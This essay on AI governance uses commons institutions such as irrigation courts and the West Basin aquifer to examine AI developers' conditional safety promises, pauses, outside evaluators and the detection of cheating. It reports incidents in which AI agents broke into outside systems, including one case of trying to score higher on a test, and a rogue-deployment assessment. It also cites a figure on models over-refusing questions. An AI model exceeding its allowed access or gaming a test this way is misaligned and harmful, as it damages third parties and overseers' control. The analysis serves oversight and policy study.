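However, a disaster in this model costs the companies only their future profits. A risk that is small compared with those profits may be far larger than the public would accept, as Jones's figures suggest. The people most exposed to that risk resemble downstream farmers, but they have no labour to withhold from the companies, so they would have to rely on customers and governments to act for them.

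### What else the simple game omits

In the simple game, neither player is ever ahead, and both learn of any cheating after one round. Real developers may be ahead or behind, and can conceal their progress for longer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if a company's work becomes visible only when it releases a product, the company can race undetected until the release. If safety research advances at half the full speed of development, six months of hidden racing would give the company a lead worth three months of development at full speed. Restraint is harder to sustain when the delay before detection is longer, but if the danger is high enough, it can survive any delay.

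Being behind may itself encourage risk-taking. Players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) chose between a safe action that moved them forward one step and an unsafe one that moved them one and a half, and those who fell behind chose the unsafe action more often. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each. The final prize was 100 points, compared with 4 for each round along the way. A prize that large gives a trailing player little reason to settle for second place. Irrigators who share a canal are not racing each other for such a prize.

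The payoffs are also fixed, but an institution can change them. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, treats Ostrom's principles as limits on destructive competition within a group. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are years in jail, and betraying the other player always saves a year. A graduated penalty lengthens the sentence according to the number of previous betrayals. If each one adds five months, a player with two on record still gains by betraying again, but a player with three does not.

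Harré writes about people and AI agents inside a company, where managers can impose such a penalty. Nobody has that authority over rival developers in two countries. His theory also relies on competition between groups, in which organisations with better rules do better and their rules spread. If the group is the whole AI industry, there is no second industry to outperform a reckless one, so better rules are unlikely to spread this way.

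### Few parties, high stakes and a decisive lead

One reason to expect an agreement is that five companies are few enough to negotiate directly, and each is large enough for its own behaviour to affect the overall danger. Blomquist and colleagues point out that a very large party may find a public good worth providing even if nobody else contributes. However, they are writing about states, and they warn that acting alone can also contribute to a race.

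*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds an advantage in having few competitors. It models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. In the model, splitting the same resources among more companies makes them spend more on speed and less on safety. In a large enough market, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Having fewer companies also has drawbacks, including higher prices and more power for those that remain.

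High stakes can also help, if the companies believe in them. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a company that stops can't start again. When the danger is high enough, each company wants to stop if and only if the other does. This is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, because neither company wants to cheat on a rival that has really stopped. But it still requires trust. If each company thinks the other is too likely never to stop, both race until disaster strikes.

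The prospect of a decisive lead could make cheating the better choice, even in the version of the simple game where restraint removes the danger. In that version, cheating was worth 5.8 points and restraint 30. If the 50 per cent chance is instead a chance that the cheat wins outright and collects a prize in the next round, cheating becomes the better choice once the prize exceeds about 54 points. That is almost twice the value of showing restraint for ever. Such a prize is implausible for a stolen turn at the canal, but not for a technology that might give its owner lasting economic or military dominance. Much therefore depends on whether developers and governments believe that such a lead is possible and that a winner could control what it had built.

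If the harm from an AI disaster is irreversible, everyone has a reason to avoid the first one, but no one gets the chance to learn from it. Irrigators learned by trial and error how much water they could take, and Mula's judges could fine a first offender only a day's wage because the damage was one missed watering. An agreement among AI developers could still treat a late report or a skipped test that leniently. But it would need a way to detect preparations for any breach that might cause a catastrophe, because a penalty afterwards would come too late.

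## Can a developer promise restraint on condition that its rivals do the same?

In the 1940s, water producers near Los Angeles were pumping too much from a shared underground basin, and none wanted to be the only one to cut back. They resolved this by signing promises that would take effect only once enough producers had signed. AI developers have also begun to make their promises depend on what rivals do, though more loosely.

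### The pumpers of West Basin

West Basin is an aquifer beside the Pacific. Cities, water companies and oil refineries pumped out water faster than it was naturally replaced, and as the water level fell, seawater seeped in. Any of them that cut back alone would have had to buy imported water while its neighbours pumped the groundwater it had saved. It might also have weakened its legal position, because Californian courts considered past pumping when they decided how much water each party had a right to.

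Ostrom recounts in *Governing the Commons* that three producers sued about 500 others in 1945, asking the court to limit everyone's pumping. The court appointed a state agency as referee to establish the facts. In its report, which West Basin Municipal Water District's *Timeline Highlights* dates to 1952, the agency called for less pumping and more imported water. The basin could safely yield about 30,000 acre-feet a year, roughly a third of what the producers were taking.

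A two-thirds cut alarmed nearly everyone, so a committee of producers negotiated a smaller one. Producers that signed the interim agreement promised to limit their pumping, but the limits would apply only once the holders of 80 per cent of the rights had signed. Signing was therefore safe, because a producer could go on pumping as before if too few others joined.

In 1955, 46 major producers agreed to pump no more than a combined 56,963 acre-feet a year. The court then enforced the agreement, and a watermaster (an official who records what each producer pumps) supervised it. The city of Hawthorne refused to sign, but the court's final judgment in 1961 limited its pumping anyway. The West Coast Basin Watermaster (2025) still publishes a yearly report.

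The agreement shows that rivals will accept limits together that none of them would accept alone. It is weaker evidence that they will accept strict enough limits, since this one was nearly twice the safe yield and public agencies also had to inject fresh water along the coast to keep seawater out. The producers could also replace the water they gave up. According to West Basin Municipal Water District's *Groundwater & Seawater Barriers*, the area now gets 57 per cent of its water from imports and only 10 per cent from the ground. An AI developer that gives up six months of progress has no outside supplier to replace it.

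### What Anthropic used to promise

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to publish a safety framework. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the framework as a promise to the public not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell short, whatever its rivals did.

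Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace how an exception in a footnote to Anthropic's policy grew. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

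Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic argued that the danger depends on what all developers do, so if one paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

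In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons. Its models had come close to some thresholds, but tests could not show whether they had passed them, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The American government had shown little interest in safety rules. And one company might be unable to provide some of the protection that future models would need. The research institute RAND, for example, had judged that nobody could yet secure a model against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

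### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic's promises about rivals are in Appendix A of the policy. The version discussed below is 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December.

| Situation | What sets off the promise | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
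| Rivals are careful | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, delaying if necessary |
| A rival has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the rival | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

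Both promises to delay depend on the term "highly capable", which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines by how far AI can automate AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It also qualifies if the pace of progress doubles, probably because of automation. If a normal year's improvements are worth a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double speed would be worth an 81-fold increase. The July revision clarified that a steady pace does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help.

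The table leaves out an important case. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals all have highly capable models, and one rival has poor safeguards. Neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic is not alone in the lead and its rivals are not all careful. The policy was rewritten to deal with this race. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, but it does not commit to doing so.

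In West Basin, by contrast, the producers could go ahead without Hawthorne. Anthropic also decides for itself whether each condition holds, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell.

### From a high starting level to a low one

Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, point out that Anthropic's promises were always conditional in principle. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not have similar ones. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

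The two versions would give the same result if everyone knew what everyone else was doing. They differ when nobody does. If Anthropic cannot tell how careful a rival is, the old policy kept its safeguards high, and the new one lets them stay low. (It has not lowered the safeguards already in place.)

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both said that their safeguards may depend on what other developers do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had actually changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework was less specific. It said that some safeguards benefit society much less unless all the relevant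 companies adopt them, and that Google DeepMind's own adoption might depend on whether others did.

A clause that lets a company weaken its safeguards can spread carelessness, since each company that uses it gives the next one a reason to do the same. A clause that raises safeguards only after rivals raise theirs may never take effect. If two companies each promise to slow down once the other does, both can keep their promises without ever slowing down. The West Basin producers also kept pumping until enough of them had signed, but their limits then took effect together, so no producer had to cut back before the others.

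### Joint declarations

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. This second promise was stronger than Anthropic's current one and did not depend on what rivals did, but each company set its own thresholds and nobody could enforce them.

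On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord was voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

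The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

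These declarations bring rivals together, which the West Basin producers also needed. But signing the Paris Call does not make other companies more likely to restrain themselves, because nothing in the document depends on how many companies sign or what they do afterwards.

### Pauses that did happen

Companies sometimes pause work without waiting for their rivals to do the same. In July 2026 it emerged that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training. Axios reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

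A slightly shorter pause followed in the autumn. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

On 30 November Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be extended in January if progress on safety was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so investors at least did not treat the delay as a disaster. But *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release,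 which need not slow work inside the company.

A rough calculation shows why short pauses are easier than long ones. METR, a group that tests AI models, has found that the length of software task they can complete on their own doubles about every four months. If one developer stands still for *t* months while a rival keeps up that pace, the rival's models will handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(*t*/4).

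| Length of pause | Rival's gain in task length |
|---|---|
| 11 days | 6% |
| 6 weeks | 27% |
| 6 months | 183% |

These pauses show that a developer will accept a small loss to fix one of its own problems, often one that has just embarrassed it. None of them tested whether a developer would hold back for half a year while a rival overtook it.

### A broken promise or an honest one?

Critics object that Anthropic let people believe it had made a stronger promise than it was willing to keep. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in its commitments for this reason, and they agree that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that its promise to pause was binding. They also think that dropping the promise makes the release of an unacceptably dangerous model more likely. A report of high risk from a company that carries on anyway will attract less notice than an actual pause,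 which would have shown the world that the danger was serious.

They nevertheless came to see the new policy more favourably than they had at first. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could also have kept the promise on paper and relied on the footnote, but that would have given it a reason to argue that its share of the danger was small. They preferred Anthropic's decision to drop the promise and explain why. Anthropic also promised regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally.

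Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, has defended it by arguing that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive duties or even a pause. But Appendix A creates the same incentive, since its promises to delay apply only after Anthropic decides that a model is highly capable or soon will be.

Another dispute concerns Anthropic's motives. The company hopes to start a "race to the top", in which good practices at one company push others to adopt them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives recruitment as an example: rivals take more interest in a safety practice once candidates tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for a leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this trade-off is a bad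 one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic's idea of the top is still "woefully inadequate", and that a company can set an example from second place.

The defence is correct that a company should not promise a result that depends on rivals it cannot control. But this does not excuse the vagueness of Anthropic's remaining promises. Without anyone's cooperation, Anthropic could name the competitors it has in mind and describe the evidence that would satisfy it.

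### Willing rivals without an agreement

By the autumn of 2026 several developers had expressed support for slowing down together. In June Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same (Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). That same week OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research. They noted that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

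Amodei proposed a plan in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) unconditionally commits Anthropic to only one part of it, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Common limits on speed would depend on other companies and, in places, on government help. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favourably. However, no joint promise to slow down followed.

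A study of West Basin helps explain why goodwill was not enough. *Institutional Capacity and the Resolution of a Commons Dilemma* (Blomquist and Ostrom, 1985) starts with a model of a fishery that has no government or court to enforce limits. As in the simple game between two developers, everyone shows restraint because of the threat that one breach will end all restraint. The model works only because its fishers know the state of the stock and one another's catch, can communicate freely, are identical, and will all carry out the threat.

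No real group meets those conditions, but Blomquist and Ostrom argue that public institutions can bring a group closer to them. In West Basin, the referee found out how much water there was and who was using it. The producers had an association to negotiate in and a court to enforce what they agreed.

AI developers differ widely, which makes a fair bargain harder. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. If all developers stop at once, those behind lose their chance to catch up with the leader. West Basin's limits also favoured those who had pumped the most, but a producer with a small share could still buy all the water it needed.

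### What a West Basin clause would need

In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking all AI developers to pause for six months, but none did. Felstead attributes this to each developer's doubt that the others would follow. A West Basin clause would remove that doubt, but it would have to be more exact than anything the developers have signed so far. The last column of this table is an invented example.

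| Element | West Basin | Anthropic's Appendix A | A possible AI clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Producers named in a lawsuit | "Competitors", without names | Six named companies |
| Threshold | Holders of 80% of the rights | All competitors with highly capable models | Five of the six, including the three leaders |
| Observable act | Pumping no more than a stated volume | Making a "strong argument" that risk is contained | Starting no training run above a stated size for three months |
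| Date | The limits began once enough producers had signed and the court approved | None | The pause starts 30 days after the fifth signature, and the offer lapses if that has not come by 30 June |

Allowing for one holdout makes an agreement much more likely. Suppose each of the six companies has an independent 90 per cent chance of signing. The chance that all six sign is 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent, while the chance that at least five do is 89 per cent. But one careless developer can undo much of what the careful ones achieve, so in this example the three leaders must all sign and only one of the other three may hold out. That lowers the chance of an agreement to about 71 per cent.

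American companies could start a short pause without Chinese developers signing on, but a long pause would use up the American companies' lead of some months and give them a reason to quit the agreement.

Others must be able to check the promised act, ideally by counting. The size of training runs is easier to measure than the strength of an argument, though a limit on size would miss improvements that come from better methods instead of more computing. Developers also need a rule for when restraint begins and ends. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers stop work on similar models, and all resume once they meet agreed safety standards.

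So far, the developers have set dates mainly for publishing documents. Anthropic, for example, plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). A first joint pause could be as short as the ones OpenAI and Anthropic have already taken alone. Each company would give up less than it did in those pauses, because its main rivals would be pausing too.

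Making such a clause precise enough to work could also make it illegal. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit their output, and Felstead warns that a court might condemn a joint pause without considering its benefits. A company that pauses on its own runs little legal risk, but named parties, duties to notify one another and penalties for leaving are all evidence of an agreement. The West Basin producers reached their agreement as part of a lawsuit, with a judge's approval. AI developers have no such case before a court, and Felstead thinks the cleanest remedy would be for Congress to require the pause.

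## Who could check on the developers, and who would trust the checker?

In Mula, anyone who walked past a flooded field could see that its farmer had stolen water. Rivals would find it harder to catch an AI developer that broke a promise not to start a large training run, because they cannot enter its data centres and may wait months before it releases anything they can examine. They would have even less chance of noticing a skipped test, which leaves no trace outside the company.

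Anyone checking on a developer would need to know about four things.

| | What a monitor would ask | What outsiders can learn without the company's help |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What can the strongest model do, including any the company has not released? | They can test released models only |
| Safeguards | Does the model refuse dangerous requests, and could a spy steal it? | They can try to trick a released model, but cannot inspect the company's security |
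| Internal use | What are AI agents doing inside the company, and who supervises them? | Almost nothing |
| Incidents | Has a model broken into a system or got round its limits? | Only what a victim or an employee reveals |

Sometimes even the company doesn't know about a gap in its own safeguards. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic was late to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen requests for signs of danger. The gap affected its protection against known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

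### Rivals who warn one another

The developers already have a channel for sharing some of this information. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in July 2023, signed an agreement on 28 March 2025 to tell one another about certain dangers. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds: flaws in models and their safeguards, attempts to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. For example, if OpenAI found a prompt that tricked its model into explaining how to grow a dangerous virus, it could warn Google before anyone tried the same prompt on Google's model.

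The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the members sharing information. SpaceX and the Chinese developers are not among them. A company that receives a warning may use it only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security, such as testing its own models or repairing its safeguards.

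In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged safety procedures, details of security flaws, and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). They had also used the exchange to write guidance on requests that could have harmless or dangerous uses. The Forum gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether all six companies contributed or one supplied most of the material. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers next.

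The agreement is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum cannot make a member admit to a skipped test, open its records or answer a rival's question. In its slides for a May 2026 workshop at NIST, the American standards agency, the Forum says it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting" (NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026)). It defends this separation by arguing that companies will share less if warning their peers can also oblige them to report to a regulator.

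That is a good reason to keep the channel as it is, especially for near misses, which a company could easily keep to itself. But it makes the Forum more like the Danube's accident warning system than a canal guard, since nobody expected that system to reveal which country was taking too much water.

### An outside evaluator with limited access

The non-profit evaluator METR has come closest to acting as an outside guard. In February and March 2026 it ran a pilot exercise at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models, read the text the models produced while reasoning, and see private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge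 or permission), but could not have made it very hard to stop.

No company could veto the public report, but each could remove private details about itself or leave the pilot partway through without METR telling anyone. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Conditional promises depend on such comparisons. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals, for instance, requires knowing how careful they are, and METR had just examined three of those rivals from the inside.

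METR's next reviews concerned Anthropic alone. On 20 October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody had given them. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they judged the company's own account of its evidence. Anthropic had the right to block the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing.

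The three reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. They had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Even a small amount of confidential access changed their opinion. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

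METR saw much more evidence for two documents that it published on 5 November, but the public saw little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other developers.

In the second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, and that METR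 calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

A doubled pace of progress is one of the two tests for a "highly capable" model in Anthropic's policy. The company's promises to delay apply only to such models, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 matters. When a measurement is this close to the threshold, the company is a poor judge of whether it has been crossed, because crossing it could trigger those promises.

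### Can a guest act as a guard?

In October Anthropic began giving METR deeper and more regular access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. Six METR employees now have desks and computers at Anthropic and can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to examiners who work inside the banks they supervise.

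Anthropic has given up its veto over what this team publishes. It can still require cuts in certain categories, such as customer data and the design of its models, and it decides what belongs in each category. METR may say publicly whether it considers a cut justified, as Sizov (2026) reports for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. This protection is useful because readers will at least know when the evaluators think Anthropic is hiding something it shouldn't.

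*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, arguing that METR has too few staff for the job and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to refuse the audit.

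METR has since contradicted Anthropic in public on matters that were awkward for the company, which answers part of this criticism. But Gyges's point about authority still holds, because a developer can turn METR away, which a bank cannot do to its examiners. In the Nepalese forests, too, guards did better where villagers paid and supervised them, which fits the wider evidence that it matters whom a monitor answers to. A comparable arrangement for AI might have all the developers pay one evaluator on a fixed contract that no single company could end. Nobody has set one up. Anthropic accepts that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it for money, and it aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support them.

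Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to prove or disprove. Making evaluators independent would not solve this. A canal guard compares the flow through a gate with a number in a rule book, but METR has to judge whether a long argument is convincing, and readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust its judgement. Evaluators could much more easily confirm that a company had carried out a promised test, or had not started a training run above an agreed size.

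### What companies reveal about themselves

The public still learns about incidents mostly from the companies themselves. Last Week in AI (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed nine cases of its models misbehaving in September 2026, and Fortune put the total at 19 by mid-October. A company that publishes 19 incidents may be more careless than one that publishes none, or it may have searched harder. The 200 offences a year recorded in fifteenth-century Castellón are ambiguous in the same way.

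Some earlier cases came to light in other ways. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI did not notice its agent had broken into Hugging Face until well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. Nolan (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters broke the story. Some employees had known for weeks.

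The Medicare case shows how delay builds up at each step. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that the Australian government gave parliament. On 19 June an OpenAI agent working on a task about medical spending hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of test and training runs.

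On 10 September OpenAI wrote to an email address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later, and on 15 September they confirmed that the weakness was real. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email. In days, the delay was

54 (to notice) + 29 (to tell the agency) + 9 (to tell the government's leaders) = 92.

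The harm was small. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles told reporters that the agent had seen grouped statistics and no personal records (Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026)). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to disclose the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). But a legal deadline for reporting would mainly have shortened the middle 29 days. OpenAI may not have known during the first 54 days that there was anything to report.

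Anthropic had a similar lapse, and an outside evaluator inadvertently helped to expose it. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet, and in July it announced that it had found three break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January. Staff found them in August while preparing files for METR, the evaluator. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

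Companies probably tidy their records before an inspection, just as farmers clear their ditches. METR's request did some good before METR read any transcripts.

### What government testers can do

Government testers don't answer to the companies, but most depend on the companies' cooperation. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, began testing frontier models under voluntary agreements. In 2025 the American testers found that an attacker could take control of a session with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites for its users. OpenAI fixed the flaw within one working day.

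The British institute has also published its own report on unsanctioned behaviour by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 during a cyber test, so the public learned of the incident from the tester as well as the developer. But the institute could not have insisted on testing the model, because no British law requires a company to hand one over.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed it to demand documents, require access to general-purpose models and test them itself. China requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, though the assessment deals largely with forbidden content.

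None of these bodies could easily reassure a developer across the Pacific. An American company would have little reason to believe a Chinese regulator's report that DeepSeek had paused, and DeepSeek would have the same doubts about an American regulator. Joint American and Chinese inspection teams could help, much as joint salt measurements do on the Colorado, but each government would first have to let foreigners inspect its most valuable companies.

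### How quickly must cheating come to light?

The game of restraint and racing makes it possible to calculate how much delay an agreement can stand. The original version assumed that the other developer noticed any cheating after one round. If cheating instead stays hidden for *k* rounds, the cheat earns 5 points in each of them and 1 point in every later round, which is worth

(5 − 4dᵏ) / (1 − d).

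Lasting restraint is still worth 3 / (1 − d), so it pays at least as well if

dᵏ ≥ 0.5.

The table uses two discount factors from the earlier example. The lower one, 0.81, includes a 10 per cent chance that each round is the last.

| Rounds before detection | Value of cheating at d = 0.9 (restraint is worth 30.0) | Value of cheating at d = 0.81 (restraint is worth 15.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 9.3 |
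| 3 | 20.8 | 15.1 |
| 4 | 23.8 | 17.3 |
| 6 | 28.7 | 20.4 |
| 7 | 30.9 | 21.5 |

At 0.9, detection has to come within six rounds, and at 0.81, within three. The sense that the race may soon end therefore halves the time monitors have.

If a round lasts a month, OpenAI's email to Services Australia came within three rounds, which is just in time even at a factor of 0.81. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in, which is too slow at either factor, and the gap in its classifiers lasted eleven months. If a round lasts three months, all of these would be fast enough at 0.9, so the comparison is only a rough guide. It is also generous, because these were accidents that the companies were trying to find or had no wish to cause, and a developer that broke an agreement on purpose would hide the evidence.

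Surprise inspections can be slower on average and still work. If an inspector has a chance *p* of exposing the cheat in each round, restraint pays when

p ≥ 1/d − 1,

which is 11 per cent at a discount factor of 0.9 and about 23 per cent at 0.81. At 11 per cent, cheating would last nine rounds on average, but it might also come out after the first. The early rounds count for most in the calculation, so that possibility is a strong deterrent. Visits on random dates could therefore let a small team like METR's cover several companies, provided that it could enter all of them.

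### Should rivals watch one another?

AI companies have a motive to watch one another, like the farmer waiting for water on the Turia, because each could lose customers to a rival that skips its tests. They also have the skill, since their engineers have built similar systems and can judge whether a rival could plausibly have made a sudden improvement without a large new training run. Some of these engineers have worked for the company they would be watching.

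A farmer cannot fake a flooded field next door, but a developer could falsely accuse a competitor of hiding a dangerous model, and the accusation might delay a product launch for weeks before anyone disproved it. Even honest suspicions can be hard to confirm. Mula's guards, for example, could not trace missing water.

Developers who inspected their rivals would also learn a great deal about their work. Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence so that other developers would not see it, and it would be very unlikely to let their employees read the originals. Competitors could also become too lenient with each other. If two companies both find a safety test expensive, each may overlook the other's failure to run it, and the people who would suffer from a disaster have no say.

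Valencia's water court deals with part of this problem by keeping the syndic of the canal concerned out of the verdict. AI developers could similarly separate accuser from judge by giving rivals the right to complain and having an embedded evaluator investigate. The evaluator would read the accused company's records and publish a short answer, such as whether a training run above the agreed size had begun, without revealing the company's methods to the accuser.

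### An AI version of taking turns

When farmers take turns drawing water from a canal, someone with a stake is always present as one turn ends and the next begins. AI developers can release models without each other's permission, but they could create a similar check by agreeing that a competitor would test each new model before its release.

Anthropic and OpenAI tried a mild form of this in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests, while OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Claude or better in most respects. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, and that its own reasoning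 models answered more but made more mistakes.

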